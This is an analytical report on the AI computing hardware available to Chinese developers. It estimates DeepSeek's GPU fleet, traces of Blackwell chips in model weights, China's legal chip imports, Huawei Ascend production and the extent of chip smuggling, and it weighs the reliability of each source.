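The traces can't supply those numbers, because a core count is a property of one chip and would be the same in a cluster of 500 GPUs or 5,000. It does add the type of chip and a latest possible date for access to it to a fleet estimate. DeepSeek released V4-Flash and V4-Pro in April 2026, and the starting weights had to exist before training began. If pre-training took about two months, DeepSeek had access to Blackwell GPUs by roughly February.

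That date fits an earlier report by the technology publication The Information, which said in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell GPUs (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). DePue's findings make the use of Blackwell much more credible, but they don't confirm the smuggling, because a GPU leaves the same trace wherever it is. DeepSeek could have used chips in China, rented them in another country, or done both.

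The weights also contain no information about who owned the chips, so K3's traces can't be used to test the US allegation, reported by Ferreira, that Moonshot both bought and rented Blackwell GPUs.

Whether anyone broke the law depends mainly on where the chips were, because all six models came out before BIS restricted renting abroad.

### Reception

Much of the press coverage claimed more than DePue did. Barmann (2026) ran the headline *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips*. Owen points out that TechCrunch did the same, while DePue's evidence covers only the creation of the starting weights. A Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article, *Забороненічіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), adds that the models were not necessarily trained entirely on Nvidia chips and that the developers may not have broken any law.

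Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* describes the evidence as strong and the technique as clever but simple. It also calls the flow of Blackwell chips to China, physical or virtual, an open secret in the industry.

According to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings by 16 November. DePue has published the code and samples of the weights, so other researchers can repeat part of the work. The V4-Flash test is the obvious one to try because it needs only a B300 and predicts specific values that can be checked. A successful repeat would confirm the seed and the layout, but not where DeepSeek trained the model.

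Nvidia and the four Chinese developers do not appear to have replied publicly to DePue's report. When The Information reported on smuggling in December 2025, Nvidia said that it had seen no evidence of such a scheme and that the idea "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek did not answer a request for comment on the article. The article relied on six unnamed sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. Nvidia's denial concerned how chips might enter China, so it doesn't contradict a finding that Chinese developers used them, whether in China or elsewhere.

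Traces in the starting weights also can't identify the chips that serve users, which may make up much of a developer's fleet. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* describes a way to identify these chips from small numerical differences in a model's output. The technique distinguished between GPUs with 84% to 100% accuracy when it had access to the model's internal workings. An outsider using a Chinese chatbot would have only the model's answers, and in that setting the technique was at best about three times as accurate as random guessing, which is too unreliable to establish what chips a company is running.

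## DeepSeek's fleet: from 2,048 chips to 50,000

DeepSeek's own publications account for GPUs totaling about 5,400 H100e in early 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated a fleet of 60,000 chips at the time, which converts to about 27,700 H100e. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that the company had about 20,000. The best-known figure, 50,000 H100s, is almost certainly wrong.

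### High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that built supercomputers to run AI for its trading. *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a 2023 Chinese business article by 暗涌Waves, reports that the fund's Firefly I held 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. High-Flyer then spent 1 billion yuan, roughly $150 million, on Firefly II, with about 10,000 A100s.

DeepSeek's engineers later confirmed the number in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which describes about 1,250 servers with eight A100s each, built in 2021. That was about a year before the first US restrictions, so the company had no legal reason to hide the purchase. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both High-Flyer and DeepSeek, co-wrote the paper.

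At the usual factor of 0.32, the A100s are equivalent to 3,200 H100e. That figure is slightly high, because High-Flyer bought a cheaper version of the chip with 40 GB of memory. In tests of 16-bit multiplication, this version reached 220 trillion operations per second, 83% of the speed of the A100s in Nvidia's own servers.

The network was a bigger weakness. Eight GPUs shared one network card, whereas each H800 in the servers that trained V3 had its own. When the engineers doubled the number of GPUs training a small mixture-of-experts model from 320 to 640, training ran only 1.64 times as fast. Firefly II was therefore better suited to experiments and smaller models than to a run like V3's.

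### How 50,000 Hopper GPUs became 50,000 H100s

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, wrote on X in November 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper GPUs. Two months later, Alexandr Wang told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have 50,000 H100s, but gave no source. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, guessed that Wang was thinking of Patel's post. Hopper GPUs also include the H800 and the H20, so calling them all H100s makes the fleet sound far more powerful.

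Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview, which spread the claim further without adding evidence. On 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues tried to correct the claim, writing that 50,000 Hopper GPUs were "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed".

### What SemiAnalysis estimated

Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest of the 50,000 would be H20s. Adding High-Flyer's A100s gives the following total:

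| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 0.32 | 3,200 |
| Total | 60,000 | | 27,700 |

For training, the 50,000 Hopper chips alone come to 24,500 H100e, about half of what 50,000 H100s would provide. For inference, they could match about 56,000 H100s if each H20 reached its best rate of about 1.2 H100s, though DeepSeek's own models would probably gain less.

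Public evidence supports parts of this estimate. The A100s are well documented, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048 H800s in its report on V3. The H20 was legal to buy, and Nvidia had made more than a million in the previous nine months, so 30,000 would have been about 3% of the supply. Patel and colleagues also mention job advertisements in which DeepSeek offered recruits unrestricted use of tens of thousands of GPUs. However, the 10,000 A100s and a few thousand H800s would nearly match that number by themselves.

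The published article gives no evidence for the other 8,000 H800s, the H100s or the exact number of H20s. For more detail, it refers readers to SemiAnalysis's Accelerator Model, a paid product. Patel and colleagues say DeepSeek had "orders for many more" H20s, so it is unclear how many of the 30,000 had arrived.

The H100s are the weakest part of the estimate and one of the most important. They provide 36% of the computing power, and removing them would lower the total to 17,700 H100e. Removing all 30,000 H20s would lower it only to 23,200 H100e. The H100 is also the only one of the four chips that High-Flyer or DeepSeek could not have bought legally for use in mainland China.

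The $1.6 billion estimate for DeepSeek's servers comes to about $27,000 per GPU. The estimate does little to confirm the chip counts, since SemiAnalysis presumably calculated it from them. Patel and colleagues were more definite about a lower figure and said they were confident DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. At the same average price, $500 million would buy about 19,000 chips, less than a third of the fleet.

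DeepSeek's first paper on R1 left out how much computing power the model had taken, and Patel and colleagues also took this omission as a sign that DeepSeek had more GPUs than it wanted to admit. DeepSeek later reported that R1 took about 5% of V3's GPU-hours, which does not support the idea of a large hidden fleet.

Even if all the counts are right, DeepSeek did not have the whole fleet to itself. Patel and colleagues say it shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading, and that the chips were spread over several locations.

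### The H800s that served users

A month after the SemiAnalysis article, DeepSeek disclosed how many GPUs had served its V3 and R1 models over 24 hours, starting at noon on 27 February 2025. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight H800s:

- 226.75 × 8 = 1,814 H800s on average
- 278 × 8 = 2,224 H800s at the peak

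DeepSeek put the day's cost at $87,072, which equals the rent for 1,814 GPUs at its assumed rate of $2 per GPU per hour.

DeepSeek had at least 2,224 H800s, the number in use at peak. These may include the 2,048 that trained V3, since that run was over, so adding the two numbers could count most of the chips twice. Counting its A100s too, DeepSeek has disclosed enough to establish about 5,400 H100e, a fifth of the SemiAnalysis total.

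Whether the disclosure also sets a maximum is less clear. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which appears to reproduce DeepSeek's explanation, says that inference ran on all the servers at busy times of day, and that some of them switched to research and training at night. Read literally, this would mean that DeepSeek had only 2,224 H800s in total. DeepSeek had the software to pause training every day, though that may seem unlikely for a company developing its next model. An and colleagues describe a scheduling system on Firefly II that interrupts a job, saves its progress and resumes it later. But DeepSeek may have meant only all the servers assigned to that service, in which case it could have had thousands more H800s elsewhere.

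The disclosure fits poorly with a fleet of 30,000 H20s. The H20's main strength is inference, yet DeepSeek was serving these models entirely on H800s, which are more useful for training. Perhaps most of the H20s were still on order, or DeepSeek used them to generate training data. The simplest explanation is that it had far fewer than 30,000 in operation that February.

### How DeepSeek got its chips

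In its technical reports on V3 and R1, DeepSeek named only A100s and H800s, which were both legal when Nvidia sold them to China. In January 2025 Nvidia called DeepSeek's work an excellent advance and said the computing power it used fully complied with export controls.

In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

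Neither side published evidence. Nvidia knows who its direct customers are but knows less about what resellers do, and it has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling. The official's claim agrees with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 10,000 H100s but may not independently confirm it, because the estimate had been public for five months and the official did not explain where the information came from. Even if DeepSeek used H100s, it could have rented them legally in another country.

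In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. In February 2026 a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell GPUs, which were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The traces in V4's weights support the official's claim about the type of chip, but don't show where the chips were. DeepSeek's job advertisement for a data centre in Inner Mongolia shows that it had plans there, but not what hardware it installed.

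### Blackwell for training, Ascend for serving

When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that some of the training had been done on Ascends. As Cunningham points out, Huawei did not specify in its statement which stage its chips were used for, and there is no proof that they were used for any of the pre-training.

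V4's Blackwell traces suggest that Ascend chips did not handle the pretraining, or at least not most of it. They could still have handled much of the post-training, since separate groups of chips can generate the answers for reinforcement learning without constantly exchanging data.

If DeepSeek had both V4 clusters at once, together they gave it an estimated 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to about 7,000 to 10,000 H100e. These would be the most powerful chips known to be in its fleet, and DeepSeek has not mentioned them in anything it has published.

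### What Liang told investors

In July 2026 a transcript of Liang talking to investors spread through Chinese chat groups. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a collection of quotations on a Chinese news site, includes his remarks about the fleet:

- DeepSeek had the computing power of about 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two.
- Training a model as large as the largest in the world would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, without counting research.
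- DeepSeek would buy as many cards as it could at a reasonable price, ideally spending its new money within six months.

The 16,000 Huawei accelerators that Liang also mentioned were an allocation, according to Cunningham, so DeepSeek had not necessarily received them.

The transcript is probably genuine, but nobody has fully authenticated it. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, a report for a Chinese business newspaper, write that institutions which had invested in DeepSeek confirmed the May 2026 meeting and its content. DeepSeek did not answer their questions, and Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, notes that neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the text. Bloomberg had not verified it either, but reported in a story carried by Fortune (2026) that DeepSeek had suspended talks on further fundraising, partly because Liang was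 frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. His reaction suggests that the transcript is not a complete forgery.

The individual numbers are less reliable than the document as a whole. The Chinese news site Huxiu warned that the transcript had been produced by speech-recognition software and tidied by an AI system, without marking who was speaking. Huxiu had not heard the recording and cautioned that figures might be wrong. Its own web page is inconsistent about one of them, giving 20,000 cards as the total for China in the short description at the top but as DeepSeek's total in the longer summary. Several outlets reporting the same number is little extra evidence, since they all worked from copies of one text.

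"H-equivalent" is also ambiguous. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* changed it to "H100 GPUs", much as Wang's remark had done with "Hopper". This time the change may not affect the estimate, because the H100, H800 and H200 have the same peak speed in AI arithmetic. But if Liang meant H20s, the fleet would equal only 3,000 H100e, less than the best estimate for V4-Pro's training cluster alone. About 20,000 H100e is therefore more believable.

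The Huawei chips should probably not count towards the May total. Liang said Huawei's Ascend 950 systems would be available in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that he expected the first training chips in the fourth quarter at the earliest. Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend 950 performs about half as well as an H100, so 16,000 of them would add about 8,000 H100e. Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Blackwell GPU gives 9,000 to 10,000 H100e.

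### Which chips arrived in spring 2026?

If most of the 20,000 H100e arrived in the month or two before the meeting, DeepSeek received more than 10,000 between about late March and late May. There was hardly any legal way to bring that many Nvidia chips into mainland China at the time, because Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H20 and almost no H200s had been delivered.

DeepSeek could have received the older Ascend 910C instead, but it would have needed at least 13,000 of them, at 0.76 H100e each. The other possibilities are smuggled Nvidia chips and Nvidia chips in another country. About 4,000 to 4,400 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs would have been enough.

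According to 李 and 温, Liang also said that DeepSeek had built all its clusters itself. If so, the company probably did not rent the Blackwell GPUs whose traces appear in V4. This makes smuggling more likely but does not prove it, because a company can install its own cluster in a foreign data centre. Liang may also have been speaking loosely, since he was answering a question about whether DeepSeek would build large clusters in future.

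### Can SemiAnalysis and Liang both be right?

Liang's account implies that DeepSeek had less than 10,000 H100e before the spring deliveries. More than a year earlier, SemiAnalysis had estimated almost three times that amount, and a company short of computing power seems unlikely to have given up so many chips.

Part of the gap could come from different ways of counting, as Liang may have left out High-Flyer's chips and the ageing A100s. He said at the meeting that Nvidia cards should be written off over five years, and by that standard the A100s from 2021 were fully written off. Leaving them out lowers SemiAnalysis's figure to 24,500, which is still far too high to match Liang's.

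Liang also had a reason to give a low number, since he was telling investors that a lack of computing power was DeepSeek's main handicap. But those investors had put billions of dollars into the company and could ask to see its assets. SemiAnalysis had no such access and showed no evidence for the H100s it counted. Its estimate for early 2025 was probably too high, and the H100s are the most doubtful part of it.

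V4 offers a rough check on Liang's figure. Adding the 2,224 H800s to the best estimates for the two Blackwell clusters gives about 9,000 to 12,000 H100e, and DeepSeek would have needed those chips before most of the spring deliveries. Only the lower end fits his account, but the cluster estimates are too rough for the difference to mean much.

Demand gives another check on the fleet's size. Cunningham infers from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that its paid services were handling 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day in mid-2026. He estimates that 16,000 Ascends running mostly V4-Flash could process 11 to 17 trillion a day, so the paid traffic would need between 3,000 and 15,000 Ascends. Even 15,000 Ascend 910Cs would equal only about 11,000 H100e. A fleet of 20,000 would therefore have capacity left for research, although the free chatbot would use some of it.

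The evidence fits a fleet of roughly 10,000 to 30,000 H100e in May 2026. That range may already be out of date, because DeepSeek had just raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). At the $70,000 per Blackwell GPU that Unemployment Labs assumes, half of that money would pay for more than 50,000 GPUs, equivalent to well over 100,000 H100e, but supply would limit how many DeepSeek could buy.

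The table rates each of the main claims. "Confidence" refers to the claim as worded in the first column.

| Claim | Source | Kind of evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s from 2021 | An and colleagues | Detailed engineering paper by DeepSeek staff | High |
| V3 trained on 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek | Company report with consistent arithmetic | Fairly high |
| DeepSeek had at least 2,224 H800s in February 2025 | DeepSeek, reported by Pandaily | Company's own operating figures | High |
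| DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s | Alexandr Wang | Remark in an interview, with no source | Very low |
| DeepSeek had access to 50,000 Hopper GPUs | Patel and colleagues | Analysts' estimate, with details in a paid model | Low to moderate |
| Those included 10,000 H100s | Patel and colleagues | Same estimate; a US official made a similar claim without evidence | Low |
| DeepSeek used Blackwell GPUs for V4 | Unemployment Labs | Traces in the published weights | High |
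| It used 3,000 to 4,000 of them | Unemployment Labs | Calculation with an assumed run time | Low to moderate |
| The Blackwell GPUs were smuggled into China | The Information; US official | Unnamed sources | Moderate |
| DeepSeek had about 20,000 H100e in May 2026 | Liang, quoted by 凤凰网科技 | Leaked transcript that investors confirmed | Moderate |
| Huawei had allocated it 16,000 accelerators | Liang, reported by Cunningham | Same transcript; delivery not confirmed | Moderate |

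## Counting legal imports and Chinese-made chips

By April 2026, China had legally imported accelerators equivalent to about 460,000 H100s, and Chinese companies had made the equivalent of another 904,000, according to ChinaTalk. These totals are an upper bound on what DeepSeek and its rivals could have bought through ordinary channels. They are better documented than any single company's fleet because Nvidia, AMD and several Chinese chipmakers report their revenue to investors.

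### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia doesn't publish how many of each GPU it sells in China. Epoch AI estimates its sales of each model from its accounts:

Number of chips = computing revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue each quarter, separating computing from networking equipment. The computing figure includes a little software and cloud income, so Epoch AI treats 95–99% of it as hardware. Epoch AI takes each chip model's share of sales mostly from what Nvidia tells investors, and chip prices from press reports and analysts.

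The H20 is the easiest chip to work through, because Nvidia designed it for China alone:

1. From February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion. The H20's share was about 13%, or $13.3 billion.
2. At an average price of about $12,200, that is 1.09 million chips.
3. From February to April 2025, H20 sales were $4.6 billion. At about $11,400 each, that is another 404,000 chips.
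4. The total is nearly $18 billion and about 1.5 million chips.
5. At 0.15 H100e per chip, they come to about 224,000 H100e.

Chinese buyers paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e), roughly three times the price of an H100, although many wanted the H20 for its memory.

Price is the main uncertainty. Epoch AI puts the price of an H20 at $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025. China bought 1.24 million chips if they all sold at the top of these ranges, or 1.79 million if they all sold at the bottom. Reuters reported that analysts put 2024 shipments at about 1 million chips and $12 billion. That is close to the result above, but the analysts may also have divided revenue by price.

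A better check is Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. (His slide gave 6 million for Blackwell because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, which is about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is about 15% too low. That is good agreement for a method built on press reports of prices. But Huang's totals exclude China, so they can't be used to check the counts of A800s, H800s and H20s.

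### What China bought legally

ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data for its list of legal purchases, which predates the H200 deliveries.

| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 1.0 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 0.19 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 0.66 | 21,500 |
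| Total | 1,966,000 | | 463,000 |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for the total. The H800 accounts for 6% of the chips but a quarter of the computing power. DeepSeek used 2,224 H800s to serve its models in February 2025, about 2% of all those sold. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek has 10,000 H800s, which would be 9% of those sold, a large share for a company of its size.

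Nvidia has never published separate revenue for the A800 or the H800. Epoch AI infers both counts from total Chinese purchases while the chips were on sale, so the split between them is uncertain. An error in the split would change the H100e estimate less than the conversion factors suggest, because the A800 was also much cheaper. At mid-range prices, $1 billion bought about 26,000 H100e in A800s or 34,000 H100e in H800s.

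The A100 count is the least certain, and ChinaTalk attributes most of the interval's width to it. Nvidia sold the same A100 worldwide, so its accounts don't separate out Chinese demand as they do for the H20. Epoch AI thinks China bought between 10% and 20% of all A100s before the controls. Epoch's sales estimates also start in 2022, two years after Nvidia launched the chip. If ChinaTalk took its count directly from those estimates, it left out earlier purchases, such as the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer installed in 2021. Even so, doubling the A100 count would raise the legal total by only 13%.

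ChinaTalk's figures imply that each AMD MI308X is worth 0.66 of an H100, which looks too high. AMD designed the chip to comply with the October 2023 rule, as Nvidia did the H20, but a ratio of 0.66 would require a TPP of about 10,500, more than twice the 4,800 at which BIS presumed it would refuse a licence. A chip below that limit is worth at most 0.30 of an H100, and one as slow as the H20 is worth 0.15. At those ratios, the 32,500 chips would come to between 4,900 and 9,900 H100e. The correction lowers the legal total by only about 3%, but it matters more for a developer whose fleet includes many of these chips.

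### Dies, yield and memory

Huawei doesn't publish its output of Ascends, so analysts estimate it from the parts that each one needs. A 910C has two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of HBM. Factories print many dies on each silicon wafer, and the share that work is called the yield. Huawei's output of 910Cs can't exceed the lower of these two numbers:

- wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ 2
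- HBM stacks ÷ 8

Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. That is probably why Huawei cut the size of each die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the newer Ascend 950, according to Epoch AI.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated both limits in the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. In violation of US export controls, Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips. Those dies were enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. Without them, Huawei would have made far fewer Ascends in 2024 and 2025.

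By September 2025, when the article appeared, a shortage of dies was no longer the main problem. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was on course to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by year-end. Patel and colleagues calculated that less than a tenth of that capacity could supply more than a million Ascend dies.

HBM was much scarcer. China had acquired about 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in December 2024, after the US announced limits on HBM but before they took full effect. Some HBM was later shipped attached to chips that didn't work, to evade the limits. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, had hardly begun producing HBM.

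Counting dies alone would have overstated Huawei's 2025 output by nearly a factor of two. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 of the older 910Bs, but they expected the memory shortage to limit Huawei to shipping 805,000 Ascends.

Other estimates for 2025 differ. The investment firm Bernstein put the total at 700,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is the most detailed, and estimates about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. That interval looks too narrow, because if the Commerce Department was right, the total would be only about 150,000 H100e even if every chip were the better model. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. That would explain the gap, but it is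 a guess.

### The other Chinese makers

ChinaTalk adds the output of nine smaller makers to Huawei's.

| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
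| Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 115,000 | 21,700 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,000 |

The smaller makers shipped almost as many chips as Huawei but account for less than a quarter of the computing power. Several of the counts for these makers stop in mid-2025, so they were already out of date when ChinaTalk published them. The ranking may also have changed. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), a think-tank paper from June, places Cambricon second, behind Huawei and ahead of T-Head.

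For listed companies, analysts can use filings instead of estimates of parts. Cambricon reported in its annual report that it made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. Some of the chips sold were small, cheap ones for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI estimates that there were 7,200 of these, based on the revenue from them and their 2024 price of about 471 yuan. That leaves about 110,000 units of Cambricon's main accelerator, the Siyuan 590, which sold for an average of about 59,000 yuan ($8,500), just below the reported market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan.

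Adding the about 25,000 sold in 2024 brings the two-year total to 135,000, a fifth below ChinaTalk's count. Sales in early 2026 may explain some of the difference.

The filings also show that Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue in 2024. According to independent reports, ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s that year, 80% of the total. At 0.26 H100e each, they would add about 5,200 H100e to ByteDance's fleet.

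ChinaTalk's 90% interval for all Chinese-made chips is wide, from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, mainly because the makers' speed claims are hard to verify. The ledger uses a value of 0.77 H100e for each 910C. If that value is instead 0.60, as DeepSeek's researchers found, the total falls to about 795,000.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It gets this figure by adding up the memory available from each source. The H100e column below uses the chips' peak speeds to convert Epoch's unit counts.

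| Chip | Units | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own estimate of Huawei's total output is 880,000 H100e. It expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in the same year. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the extremes of the estimate. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

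The 950PR lets Huawei produce more chips than its HBM supply would otherwise allow, but its memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C. Huawei designed it to process prompts and reserved its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which suits text generation. Many developers would therefore not choose the 950PR for generating text, yet it makes up more than 40% of Huawei's estimated computing power for the year.

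Huawei's revenue offers a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that the company expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing by Epoch AI's unit counts gives about $9,400 per chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026. The 2025 price is close to Cambricon's, but the 2026 price is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's assumption that a 950DT costs about $20,000. At that price, the 320,000 950DTs would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving only about $4,700 for each of the other chips. Either the 950DT is much cheaper than Epoch AI assumes, or Huawei expected to sell fewer than 1.5 million Ascends when it made its forecast.

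### Chips made and chips used for training

Few Chinese-made chips are known to have trained a leading model. Unemployment Labs' best estimates for the clusters behind five recent Chinese models total 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwell GPUs, or roughly 15,000 to 23,000 H100 equivalents. Chinese companies had produced chips worth 904,000 H100 equivalents, so the clusters amount to about 2% of that output. The four developers of those models apparently still preferred Nvidia.

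Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Divided ownership may be another obstacle to training on Ascends, since hundreds of thousands of chips spread among many buyers don't give any one developer a large cluster.

LongCat-2.0 is the best candidate for an exception. Meituan says it trained the model on "AI ASIC superpods". Huawei's Ascends are an obvious possibility, since Huawei calls its large systems SuperPoDs, but the phrase would also fit other makers' accelerators. If Meituan did use Chinese chips, a capable team can train a large model on them. Most of the 904,000 H100e might still be unsuitable for that work, because about 600,000 of the chips are old 910Bs and many of the others are designed for inference.

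The number of Chinese-made chips a developer has is better evidence of how many users it can serve than of how large a model it can train.

### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has also estimated chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. That is about 800,000 H100e, at 2.5 H100e per B300. Grunewald expected about 60% of this total to be legally imported H200s, about 25% to be Huawei's Ascends, and the rest to be smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad for Huawei through intermediaries. The forecast excluded rented chips.

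The forecast 60% is equivalent to about 480,000 H200s. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that it was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 H200s, a fifth of the forecast number. The United States had approved ten buyers, so this is compatible with reports that several large internet companies each received about 10,000.

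A much larger number of H200s may be in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who estimate the stockpile at about 600,000 chips. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, six times the revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. The count may be wrong, or Nvidia may still own most of the chips, since it records revenue only when it delivers to a customer. Including them would put H200 acquisitions well above the forecast. They should not count towards any developer's fleet yet, because Beijing has not let them in and Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them.

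Grunewald's forecast was too low for Huawei. A 25% share is about 200,000 H100e, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of the company's 2026 output. The forecast was reasonable at the time. Patel and colleagues had expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, or about 190,000 to 230,000 H100e. They had also expected China's foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, however, enough remained for hundreds of thousands of 910Cs in 2026, and Huawei avoided the HBM shortage for half of its chips by building the 950PR without HBM.

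The forecast's total was more accurate than its breakdown. Huawei's estimated output and the H200s Nvidia sold come to about 980,000 H100e, not counting smuggled chips. That is above the central forecast but well within the interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million. Some of Huawei's output may not reach customers until 2027, because the company planned to release the 950DT only in the fourth quarter.

Huawei accounts for about 90% of the 980,000. The Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce predicted in August that Chinese chips would take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market this year (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026). A developer that expanded its fleet in 2026 by buying chips openly in mainland China therefore probably bought mostly Huawei's Ascend chips.

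## Estimating smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, more than the country's total legal imports. This estimate is much less certain than the one for legal imports, because Nvidia records a smuggled GPU as an ordinary sale to a customer outside China.

Epoch AI's April 2026 model estimates the flow of smuggled chips both where they leave the legitimate supply chain and where they are sold in China. The diversion estimate starts from known schemes to send chips to China, and the resale estimate starts from the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market. The two totals should be roughly equal because they cover the same chips.

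### Two cases make up most of the evidence

Epoch AI's diversion estimate draws on twelve cases from indictments and press investigations. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to 282,000 H100s. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of that computing power.

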